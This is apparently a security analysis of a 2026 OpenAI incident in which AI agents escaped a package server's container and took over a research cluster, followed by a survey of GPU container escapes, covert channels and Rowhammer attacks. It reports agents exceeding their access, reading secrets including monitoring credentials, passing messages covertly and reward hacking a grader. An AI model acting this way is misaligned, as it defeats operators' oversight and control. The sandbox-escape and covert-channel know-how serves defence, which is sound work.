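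The agents escaped from the package server's container, not from an agent's sandbox. A developer may well run agents' code in virtual machines but leave a package server in an ordinary container, because the server is trusted software. Once agents can run commands on that server, its container has to confine them as securely as a sandbox would.

The other line of activity involved agents of a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's Astra, in a separate evaluation run. These agents did not need to steal the signing key. The earlier model's agents had left signing material, the means to decrypt it and code for producing credentials in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone with access to the server could read without logging in. The new agents found these files and made themselves administrators of the mirror, as the earlier agents had. Both the cache's access control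 and the clean-up between runs had failed.

These agents later became administrators of the Kubernetes cluster, which OpenAI's summary describes as a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machine environments. The speakers at the Black Hat talk, which Willison quotes, gave part of the explanation. They said that some service accounts, the identities under which programs act in Kubernetes, had too many permissions, and that agents had obtained cloud credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service. The boundaries that failed were therefore permissions in the control plane and in the cloud account.

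The agents used their new rights to start a workload with access to the host machine's file system. They also obtained tokens for OpenAI's secrets store, its cloud identity service and the automated build and deployment system for the container service. Agents read 956 secrets, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with those sensor credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring, although OpenAI does not report that any agent did.

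Agents used the cloud credentials to create public load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines. OpenAI says these potentially exposed a limited part of the container service. Until then the agents had mostly opened ways out of the research environment, but the load balancers could also have let outsiders in.

The accounts disagree on how these events were connected. In the talk, agents first exploited the kernel flaw, then used root access and over-permissioned accounts to take control of the cluster. The technical report treats the kernel flaw and the reuse of the signing key as separate episodes. In the timeline, agents read the secrets 76 minutes before the first listed use of the kernel flaw. If those times are right, agents did not need the flaw to read the secrets, and patching the kernel alone would not have protected the secrets.

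Five agents built on the work of others that day to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to a later, more detailed account from OpenAI quoted in November in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of rollouts, including the models' chain of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work). It found that the training run in which agents increasingly probed their infrastructure had contributed to the persistent research model. Some of that probing earned rewards, as in the task with the social-media timestamp.

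In another case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test with inputs but not see. The task's designers had put the original, which served as the reference answer, in a separate environment. The agent found a way to write files into that environment through the testing interface, copied the library into its submission and received a positive reward. In its reasoning, it had wondered whether this was a "grading integrity issue", then decided that it was fine.

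The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same during the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour spread from tasks in which agents have an official tool for delegating work to each other. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without that tool, and the evidence for the rise comes from a single run.

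Tasks that agents could not solve played a large part in the takeover. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, but Wijk and colleagues explain that others are impossible because the named vulnerability can't be used to break into the target.

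Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. Difficult tasks keep agents working longer, so it is hard to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time. In either case, the agent has more opportunity to explore whatever it can reach from its sandbox.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The scale was unusual, but the first two factors were already present on 8 May, when one agent with a broken spreadsheet task started testing the mirror by itself. OpenAI also acknowledges that infrastructure faults and the size of its training runs make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Developers should therefore expect some agents in any large run to get stuck, and should decide which services agents can reach with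 that in mind.

### Missed alerts

In late May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an internal OpenAI team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the communication was.

On 27 June a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many network ports to see which services answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. Cybersecurity evaluations are supposed to produce behaviour that looks like an attack, which may have made the alert seem less serious. But the agents were supposed to attack only targets inside the evaluation, and the port sweep was in the wider research environment.

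Responders acted on the 5 July alert, but they treated the compromised server as the problem, and the evaluations restarted two days later. Hugging Face announced its break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own incident only on 20 July, when credentials found in its investigation turned out to be among those stolen from Hugging Face.

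OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, and they covered many of its training runs, but OpenAI says they did not run on these evaluations. It also says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI had by then used examples from this incident to improve its monitoring methods, so the test favoured the system. The test also doesn't show whether the people receiving the alert would have stopped the run. The responders on 27 June had understood much of what was happening and let it continue.

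### The first containment measures

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads that agents had created in the cluster, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym from running anywhere, cut back the container service's outbound traffic and blocked new public load balancers. It wiped and reinstalled the worker nodes known to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage. The rebuild was a sensible precaution, since intruders with administrator access may have left other ways back in.

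OpenAI also changed the isolation of the container service. It required every workload to run in a microVM and at first blocked all outbound traffic from them. The company also blocked access to Artifactory, then removed Artifactory from the service.

Removing Artifactory was a more important change than adding microVMs. MicroVMs guard against takeovers like those of 9 July, but they would not have stopped the notes in May or the internet access on 8 July, because those agents only needed to contact the mirror. A microVM around each sandbox also would not have prevented the kernel escape on 19 July, which started from the mirror's own container. But agents still need packages, so a developer that removes a mirror has to supply them another way. OpenAI took up this problem in its later redesign.

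By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down, and it had locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the research model and its derivatives. On 28 July it said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and withdrawn it from researchers. The next day staff shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. The failure had come to light in an evaluation, but it also delayed training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August.

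### What remains unknown

The outside review covers only part of these events. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 agent transcripts, almost all from 7 July or later. Their scope ended on 13 July and excluded both the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out. Their findings are good evidence about the message board and the Hugging Face attack, but cannot confirm what happened in May or on 19 July.

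The evidence for those events comes from OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but as an adviser retained for OpenAI's response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, observes that OpenAI's report is nearly all text, while Hugging Face's own post-mortem includes code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's account is more credible because it discloses several facts that reflect badly on the company, including the ignored alerts. Outsiders still have little evidence they can use to check the sequence of events on 19 July.

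OpenAI has not publicly established whether the agents could have reached the accelerators used for training or the weights of its models. It says that the incident did not affect customer data or the functionality and availability of its products, but that statement does not cover training hardware or weights. The cluster the agents controlled supported virtual machines for agents' code, which rarely needs accelerators, so the trainer and its checkpoints may well have been elsewhere. But the agents also had access to cloud identity and secrets services, which can connect clusters with separate hardware. The answer depends on what the 956 secrets gave access to and what the stolen identities were allowed to do, and OpenAI has described only a few of these secrets and identities.

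The immediate purpose of locking the research model's weights on 23 July was to prevent further use of the model, which had attacked real systems. The lock does not show that anyone had stolen the weights. OpenAI also announced tighter controls on access to weights in general, which it described as a response to both the incident and the abilities of its upcoming Astra model.

An intruder could also affect training by tampering with the grading of rollouts, which does not require reaching the accelerators. OpenAI has not said whether any training rollouts were running on the compromised cluster on 19 July.

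## Container escapes on GPU servers

OpenAI's agents escaped a container on 19 July 2026 through a flaw in the host machine's Linux kernel. A container on a GPU server also depends on its host's kernel, as well as on a GPU driver and a set-up program that run with high privileges. Security researchers have found several ways to escape containers through this extra software. These flaws affect developers who run agent code on the machines that train the agent, or who give agents GPUs for machine-learning tasks.

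### What a GPU adds to a container

Tools such as Docker and Kubernetes start ordinary containers with a small program, usually runc. It sets up the container, applies security limits and starts the program inside. The container's files come from an image, which may contain code from anyone.

A program that uses a GPU also needs device files, which it uses to send requests to the GPU's driver. Part of the driver runs inside the host's kernel, so a flaw there can be as serious as one in the kernel itself. On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its GPU drivers and rated 63 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). The count covers Windows as well as Linux, so only some of them would matter on a training server.

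On 6 December 2026 NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, disclosed a break-in that it attributed to a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that the attacker reached a container, that malicious code was later found on some hypervisors, and that some customers' virtual servers contacted outside addresses. TMTPost's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* dates the first attempt to 29 November. NHN Cloud has not named the flaw or the driver version, so it is unclear how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors.

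A GPU container also needs software libraries that match the host's driver. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit supplies them. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, the toolkit adds a step called a hook to the container's startup. The hook runs on the host with high privileges and makes the device files and libraries available inside the container while some of the container's security restrictions are not yet in force. It therefore handles files from a possibly malicious image when a mistake can affect the host directly.

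### Flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

On 1 September 2024, Wiz's researchers reported a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, that let anyone who controlled a container image escape from the container. They had originally wanted to know whether customers of AI services who shared a GPU could see each other's data, but they put that question aside when they saw how much of the toolkit an attacker could reach.

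The toolkit checked certain library files in the container and mounted them a moment later, assuming they had not changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. A malicious image could change the files between the two steps and gain read access to the host's entire file system, and Wiz used that access to take full control of the host. At some cloud providers, an attacker could use the flaw to take over a whole Kubernetes cluster that several customers shared. On a host that also trains models, the same access would expose checkpoints on the local disk, the trainer's credentials and every other sandbox.

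NVIDIA released a fix for the Container Toolkit flaw on 26 September 2024, and CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) rates the flaw's severity at 9.0 out of 10. But the fix was incomplete, as Wiz and Trend Micro later reported. The remaining vulnerability has its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025) dates to 12 February 2025. Administrators who had promptly installed the September update were still vulnerable more than four months later.

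The affected code let a container use its own versions of some GPU libraries for backward compatibility. NVIDIA now turns this feature off by default. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-23359*, offers a workaround for programs that need those libraries, but warns that the workaround may make some containers less portable. In April 2025, the record listed a proof of concept for the flaw but no attacks.

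Wiz found another escape the following year and called it NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266). One of the toolkit's hooks inherited environment variables (settings a program reads when it starts) from the container image, so the image's author could change how a privileged program on the host behaved. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to a subtle misconfiguration and says an attacker on shared hardware could have stolen or altered other customers' models. NVIDIA's bulletin, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), rates its severity 9.0 and says administrators who cannot update can switch off the hook.

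INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) describes another time-of-check to time-of-use error in the toolkit, published on 1 July 2026, that could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, no workaround meets the company's standards, so updating is the practical remedy.

| Flaw | Made public | Severity | What the toolkit wrongly trusted | Fixed in toolkit version |
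|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | That files in the container stay the same after a check | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | The same | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | Settings that came from the image | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | That something stays the same after a check | 1.19.1 |

Attaching GPUs through the Container Device Interface, a standard format for describing devices to containers, has given only partial protection. The 2024 flaw did not affect systems that used the interface, but NVIDIAScape did affect them if their toolkit was older than version 1.17.5.

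Exploiting the toolkit flaws that Wiz described requires a malicious image, and an agent that only runs commands in a container does not normally choose the image. But some tasks may ask agents to build and start containers, and developers often assemble task images from public repositories. Agents can also tamper with stored images, as OpenAI's agents did in the package mirror's cache. On a GPU host with a vulnerable toolkit, starting a container from a malicious image could be enough to compromise the host.

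### Flaws in runc and the kernel

Containers without GPUs have had the same kind of problem. On 5 November 2025, Aleksa Sarai, an engineer at the Linux company SUSE, announced three flaws in runc, each with a severity score of 7.3. All three could let an attacker escape the container by writing to protected files in /proc, a directory through which programs read and change kernel settings. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) explains that the attacks depend on starting a container with a custom mount configuration, which a malicious image's build file can supply. The scores are for runc alone, and Sarai expected much higher ones for systems such as Kubernetes that use it over a network.

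The errors were easy to make, and two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws. Another runc flaw followed in 2026 that let a malicious image delete or create certain files on the host. Docker's way of preparing images happens to block it, but Docker's *CVE-2026-41579* notes that Podman and containerd, two other widely used container tools, lack this protection.

Kernel flaws are more dangerous in one respect, because code in a running container can exploit them without controlling the image. In April 2026 Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in Linux since 2017. It lets an ordinary user become root, and the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) recommended urgent patching of shared hosts and Kubernetes machines. The main version of Linux had received a fix on 1 April, but distributions were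 still delivering it when Schneier published *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026). On 1 May Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that a working exploit was already circulating.

AI helped find Copy Fail. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes, says Theori's AI system found it in about an hour from a single prompt. A capable agent might find another previously unknown kernel vulnerability from inside a sandbox, in which case a fully patched kernel would not be enough to contain it.

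### How often models escape in tests

The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford have measured how well models escape from containers with known weaknesses. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) presents their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, which has 18 tasks with weaknesses in Kubernetes, the container runtime or the kernel. In each task, the model works in a container inside a virtual machine and has to read a file stored on the virtual machine, outside the container. The model is told to escape but not which weakness is present.

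In the original tests, models had five attempts at each task. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, although a later passage gives 56% for Opus. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, escaped much less often, in 18% and 16% of attempts. Leading models usually escaped when the container had an obvious misconfiguration, such as access to Docker's control interface. No model escaped at the two hardest difficulty levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

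Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, passed that ceiling after about two months, escaping at least once in every task. Marchand and colleagues compare this result with Opus 4.5's 56%, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement. The Mythos Preview result counts a task as a success if any of several attempts succeeded, whereas the 56% is an average over all attempts. Mythos Preview could also use 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million. It failed 14 times, so if it made five attempts at each of the 18 tasks, it escaped in about 84% of attempts.

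In all 14 failures, the sandbox stopped responding after the model tried a destructive exploit. The benchmark counts such crashes as failures because they end the attempt and would attract attention. But kernel exploits often froze the whole virtual machine, and a similar crash on a host that agents share with the trainer would also stop the training job.

These rates do not show how often an agent would try to escape during training, because the models had instructions to escape, no one was monitoring them, and the researchers had planted each weakness. *SandboxEscapeBench* also excludes attacks on hypervisors. Other benchmarks measure different things. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes RedCode, which tests whether agents will run or write risky code, and SandboxEval, which looks for leaks in the testing framework itself. Marchand and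 colleagues do show that a container with a known, unpatched flaw is a weak barrier to a model trying to reach something outside it.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Use of known flaws | New flaws and incomplete fixes |
| Rootless containers | Escapes that need root's powers on the host | The shared kernel and GPU driver |
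| gVisor | Most direct requests to the host's kernel | The GPU driver and the toolkit |
| MicroVMs | Attacks on a kernel shared with the host | The hypervisor and host code that serves it |
| Separate hosts for agent code | Direct access to the trainer after an escape | The network and shared services |

Patching is necessary, but it can disrupt a busy cluster. Sarai's fix for runc took more than 20 patches. An early version sometimes failed to start containers on heavily loaded machines, with a failure rate of about 3% in his harshest test. A training system that starts thousands of sandboxes at once could well create such a load. Sarai corrected this before the public release, but Ubuntu's *USN-7851-2* (2025) later fixed other problems caused by Ubuntu's own runc update. Kernel updates usually require a restart, which interrupts training on a GPU host.

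Rootless containers run the container software as an ordinary user, so an attacker who escapes gains fewer powers. Sarai recommended them against one of the runc flaws and user namespaces against the other two. Amazon's training sandboxes run as root without user namespaces, so they would have depended on the patch. The maintainers of LXC, an older container system, consider any container without user namespaces fundamentally insecure. But Copy Fail works for ordinary users, so removing root's powers does not stop it. Rootless containers are also incompatible with some software that requires real root access. Configuring Kubernetes not to run containers as root is a weaker measure, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46680* (2026) describes a flaw in containerd that let a crafted image bypass that setting.

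gVisor has a separate kernel, so it is a good defence against flaws like Copy Fail. It is less effective with GPUs, because it has to forward GPU requests to the host's driver and can still use NVIDIA's toolkit. Wiz confirmed that the 2024 toolkit flaw also exposed the host's files to gVisor containers, although Wiz's method of taking full control needed changes on some Linux distributions. Specialised agent sandboxes can also have serious flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reported that in August 2026 NVIDIA fixed an escape flaw, rated 9.9 for severity, in its OpenShell sandbox.

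An agent that exploits a kernel flaw like Copy Fail inside a microVM gains control only of that virtual machine. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose advice Marchand and colleagues cite, treats hypervisor isolation as the bare minimum and also recommends a container inside the virtual machine.

Virtual machines have flaws too. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* includes Januscape, a July 2026 escape from KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. In August 2026 the cloud company Vercel offered a total of $1 million in prizes for breaking out of its sandboxes. Yibelo's *PwnEscape* recounts that within three days, researchers at the security firm pwn.ai had found a flaw that let a virtual machine read small pieces of the host's memory. The flaw was in the host's ordinary Linux networking code, so a perfect hypervisor would not have prevented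 it. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers read host memory in Vercel's live service but ran code on the host only in a laboratory.

Giving a GPU to a virtual machine is also harder than giving one to a container. The usual method, passthrough, assigns a whole physical GPU to one virtual machine. The driver then runs in that machine's own kernel, so a driver flaw no longer gives an attacker a direct route to the host. But a task that needs a tenth of a GPU occupies all of it. Passthrough also generally requires the host to reserve all of the virtual machine's memory in advance, so microVMs lose much of their advantage in starting quickly and fitting many sandboxes onto one server. Firecracker long lacked GPU passthrough, so developers have often had to use heavier software such as QEMU. A rented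 cloud server is often already a virtual machine, in which case the GPU has to pass through two layers of virtualization.

NVIDIA's vGPU software avoids some of this waste by dividing a GPU among several virtual machines, but it adds privileged software on the host that all of them depend on. The September 2026 bulletins listed a critical flaw in vGPU.

Agent code that doesn't need a GPU is better run in microVMs on separate CPU machines. An escape would then reach a machine with no GPU driver, no toolkit and, if the developer has set it up carefully, no weights or useful credentials. The agent could still attack whatever that machine can reach over the network. Amazon's sandboxes cost little, so expense is a poor reason to keep agent code on training hosts.

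Tasks that need a GPU should run on a separate group of GPU machines, in virtual machines that are given whole GPUs. The hosts should hold no checkpoints or training credentials. This is expensive because training runs can't use the GPUs set aside for agents. A developer could save money by using older or smaller GPUs, since many machine-learning exercises don't need the hardware that trains a frontier model.

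## Side channels and memory faults on shared GPUs

To save money, a developer may let several agents share one GPU, or run an agent's machine-learning task on a GPU that the trainer also uses. File permissions and separate memory spaces are meant to isolate these programs, but researchers have found ways for one program to use the shared chip to learn about another, or damage its data, without escaping a sandbox.

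### What programs on a GPU share

A GPU has many compute units, each with a small, fast working memory called local memory. They all share a larger cache, called L2, and the GPU's main memory. When programs take turns on a GPU, one may leave behind data that the next one can read.

Programs that run at the same time on a GPU compete for space in its cache. If one program pushes another's data out, the other's next access to that data takes longer. A program can time its own accesses to infer what the other is doing, and this is called a side channel. If both programs cooperate, one can cause delays on purpose and the other can read them as ones and zeros. This is a covert channel, and in RL training it could let two rollouts exchange answers even if they shared no files or network connection.

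Separate GPUs in one server often share a driver and fast links. One such link, NVIDIA's NVLink, lets one GPU use another's memory directly. Heavy use of one row of cells in a memory chip can also change the data in nearby rows.

### Data left in local memory

In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed that some GPUs did not clear local memory between programs. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) describe tests on 11 devices from seven vendors. One program filled local memory with a known value and another looked for it. They found leaks on devices from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, and Google found them on some Imagination devices. NVIDIA said its GPUs were unaffected, possibly because earlier research had exposed similar leaks in them.

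Sorensen and Khlaaf showed that one user of an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop card, could eavesdrop on another user's conversation with an open language model of 7 billion parameters. Each operation on the GPU leaked about 5.5 MB, which added up to about 181 MB per query. The eavesdropper could identify the model from this data, then work out its response by combining the public copy of its weights with leaked data from its last layer. Putting the two users in separate Docker containers did not prevent the leak.

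The recovered text was readable but had repeated, missing and wrong words. The researchers had replaced one part of the chat software with a more typical implementation that suited the attack. The method needs a public copy of the weights, so it would not work in the same form against a company's private model. The researchers did not test AMD's data-centre accelerators.

The fix is for the GPU to clear local memory before another program can run. One AMD driver already cleared it, but as a separate operation, so a third program could read the data before it was cleared.

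### Leaks between linked GPUs

Running programs on separate GPUs does not always prevent leaks. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) studied NVIDIA's DGX-1, a server with eight P100 data-centre GPUs connected by NVLink. They found that each GPU's L2 cache holds data from that GPU's memory, even when another GPU requests it. A program on one GPU can therefore compete for cache space on another and time its memory accesses there, with only an ordinary user's privileges.

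Two cooperating programs on different GPUs exchanged data at 3.95 MB per second, with an average error rate of 1.3% over 1,000 runs. At that speed, copying the 61 GB of weights in Qwen3-32B would take a little over four hours. But the channel can only carry weights that the sender is already able to read.

Dutta and colleagues used the cache as a side channel to identify which of six standard programs was running on the other GPU, with 99.91% accuracy on 7,200 test samples. They also observed a small neural network during training. The average number of cache misses rose from 5,653 with 64 neurons in the hidden layer to 10,197 with 512, and the recordings showed how many times the program had gone through its training data. An attacker could learn something about a model's design from these measurements, but nothing about the values of its weights.

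The experiments ran on an otherwise idle machine, and other programs on a busy server would add noise. The P100 is also several generations old, and the attack needs a direct NVLink connection between the two GPUs.

More recent work suggests that the problem extends beyond that server. Zhang, Marquez and Nazaraliyev (2025), in *NVBleed*, measured congestion on NVLink itself and sent more than 70 kilobits per second between two GPUs, with an error rate of 4.78%. They could also distinguish 18 applications, and they found leakage between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud. Giving each agent its own virtual machine and GPU therefore doesn't stop every leak if NVLink connects that GPU to someone else's.

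### One flipped bit

Unlike a side channel, which reveals information, a memory fault can change it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge that the hardware regularly refreshes. Reading one row of cells many times between refreshes can drain charge from nearby rows until a bit flips, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers have studied it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to show it on a discrete NVIDIA GPU.

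Tests covered four memory banks on each of three GPUs, with error correction off. An RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, had eight bit flips, with at least one in every bank. A laptop RTX 3080 and an A100, a data-centre GPU, had none.

Even eight flips were enough to ruin image-recognition models. The models stored their weights in a 16-bit format called FP16, which has a sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that encode a number *E*, and ten fraction bits that encode a number *M*. An ordinary value in this format equals

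(−1)ˢ × 2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *M*/1024)

Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent *E*, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277, which can far outweigh the weights around it and distort everything the later layers calculate. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes a weight by at most about 0.1%.

Lin and colleagues made 50 attempts on each model, with the flip landing on a different weight each time. The table gives the accuracy of the model's first guess in the most damaging attempt for one exponent flip and one fraction flip:

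| Model | Before | After an exponent flip | After a fraction flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would score 0.1%, so the damaged models were useless. After eight of the 50 attempts, the models had already lost an average of more than 99% of their original accuracy.

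The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU and used a memory manager that quickly reassigns freed memory, which made it easier to place the victim's weights on a vulnerable spot. The researchers tested only finished models. During training, a weight that suddenly grew 65,536-fold would probably cause a visible jump in the loss, and the developer could return to an earlier checkpoint. An agent might sabotage a run this way, but it would struggle to steer what the model learns.

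### Error correction and the attacks of 2026

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the hardware find and repair errors. On the A6000, one extra byte protects every 16 bytes of data. ECC can correct one wrong bit and detect two, so it would have corrected all eight flips in *GPUHammer*. The extra bytes take up about 6% of the memory. Lin and colleagues found that ECC reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10%. Workstation cards usually have ECC off by default because of this memory use and these slowdowns.

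Several research groups soon found more serious uses for the flips by targeting the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. Hu, Brown and colleagues (*GDDRHammer*) and a separate team (*GeForge*) used this approach to take over the host computer. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), both attacks required turning off the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can use. Many machines ship with the IOMMU off.

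In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) gained root access to the host even with the IOMMU on. Using an A6000 with ECC off, they corrupted data that the GPU driver trusted. They also read cryptographic keys and language-model weights from other programs' GPU memory. Gaining root access does not require another user on the GPU, so an agent with sole use of the card could in principle take over its host.

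NVIDIA had recommended ECC as the main defence. But *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found a way to cause far more flips on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, the attack caused about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. At these rates, two or three flips sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes.

With ECC on, the A6000 had 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one that it wrongly treated as correctable and made worse. Each detected error forced a GPU reset, about once an hour on average. If recovery takes 20 minutes, the machine is unavailable almost a quarter of the time. Both kinds of error could also be used to become root on the host, though the detected errors worked only when the IOMMU was off. Preparation took about four days, after which gaining control of the GPU's memory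 took less than two minutes.

According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), a research-computing organisation, told its members that the GPUThor attack has no CVE number. A scanner that relies on CVE lists could therefore miss affected cards.

These findings matter less for the GPUs that train frontier models. Data-centre accelerators such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, and newer versions have error correction built into the chips. *GPUThor* found no bit flips on an A30, a data-centre card with HBM2. It also found none on an A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 or several newer workstation cards.

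This is encouraging but doesn't prove that those cards are safe. The researchers tested only 1 GB of memory on each, using methods they had developed for the four vulnerable cards. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after around 20,000 activations of a row. *GPUBreach* adds that NVIDIA's Rowhammer notice suggests Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the generations used for much recent training, may be affected. The number of flips per gigabyte on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold in little more than a year, so a negative result from 2025 or 2026 may not last.

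### Partitioned GPUs

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits one data-centre GPU into partitions, each with its own compute units, section of the L2 cache and path to memory. It suits agent tasks that need only part of a GPU, and DeepSeek's agent platform uses partitioned GPUs. Because each partition has its own memory banks, Lin and colleagues expect MIG to stop one tenant from corrupting another's data with the attack described in *GPUHammer*, though they did not test this.

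MIG leaves some components shared between partitions. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) examines the GH200, which combines a CPU and a Hopper GPU. Hardware counters track how often the GPU uses data in the CPU's memory, and the driver moves frequently used data closer to the GPU. All partitions share the counters and the driver, so activity in one partition can change how soon another's data moves.

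Cooperating programs in different partitions used the counters to send about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. A second channel, based on delays in the driver, reached 8,100 bits per second with a 4% error rate. At the higher speed, copying Qwen3-32B's weights would take nearly two years, but sending a 4 KB answer to a coding task would take about four seconds. The greater concern for RL training is therefore that rollouts could share answers.

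The researchers also used the driver's delays to identify which of 20 language models was running in another partition, with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when they trained their classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's. For a small Gemma model handling one prompt at a time, they estimated the combined length of prompt and response with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but they used only 20 prompts.

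NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and tenants who do not trust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not require a shared link. NVIDIA's judgement is reasonable for a cloud customer who worries about leaking the contents of a prompt, but less reassuring for a developer who needs independent rollouts, because even a slow channel can carry an answer from one rollout to another.

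The GH200's tight connection between CPU and GPU makes it unusual, but earlier studies found other leaks in MIG. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite research on a shared store of memory addresses, on leakage between cache partitions, and on channels through memory and the links between GPUs. The MIGraine attack worked even when each partition had its own virtual GPU. MIG still prevents many kinds of interference between programs, but its partitions do not isolate them as fully as separate GPUs would.

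### Which results matter for agents in training

All the attacks require code on a GPU in the same server as the target, and most require the same GPU:

| Result | Hardware | Where the attacking code runs | What an agent might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LeftoverLocals* | AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs | Same GPU | Data from another rollout |
| *Spy in the GPU-box* | P100, data-centre | Another GPU linked by NVLink | A channel to another rollout |
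| *NVBleed* | GPUs linked by NVLink | Another linked GPU, sometimes in another virtual machine | A channel to another rollout |
| *GPUHammer* | A6000, workstation | Same GPU | Damage to another program's model |
| *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor* | A6000, workstation | A GPU attached to the target host | Root access to that host |
| *PAGE404* | GH200, data-centre | Another partition of the same GPU | A channel to another rollout |

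None of these attacks works if the agent shares only a network with the trainer. However, *GPUThor* cites a 2018 Rowhammer attack over a network. It targeted ordinary server memory using RDMA, a technique that lets machines access each other's memory directly. Training clusters often use RDMA for speed, but agents' sandboxes don't need it.

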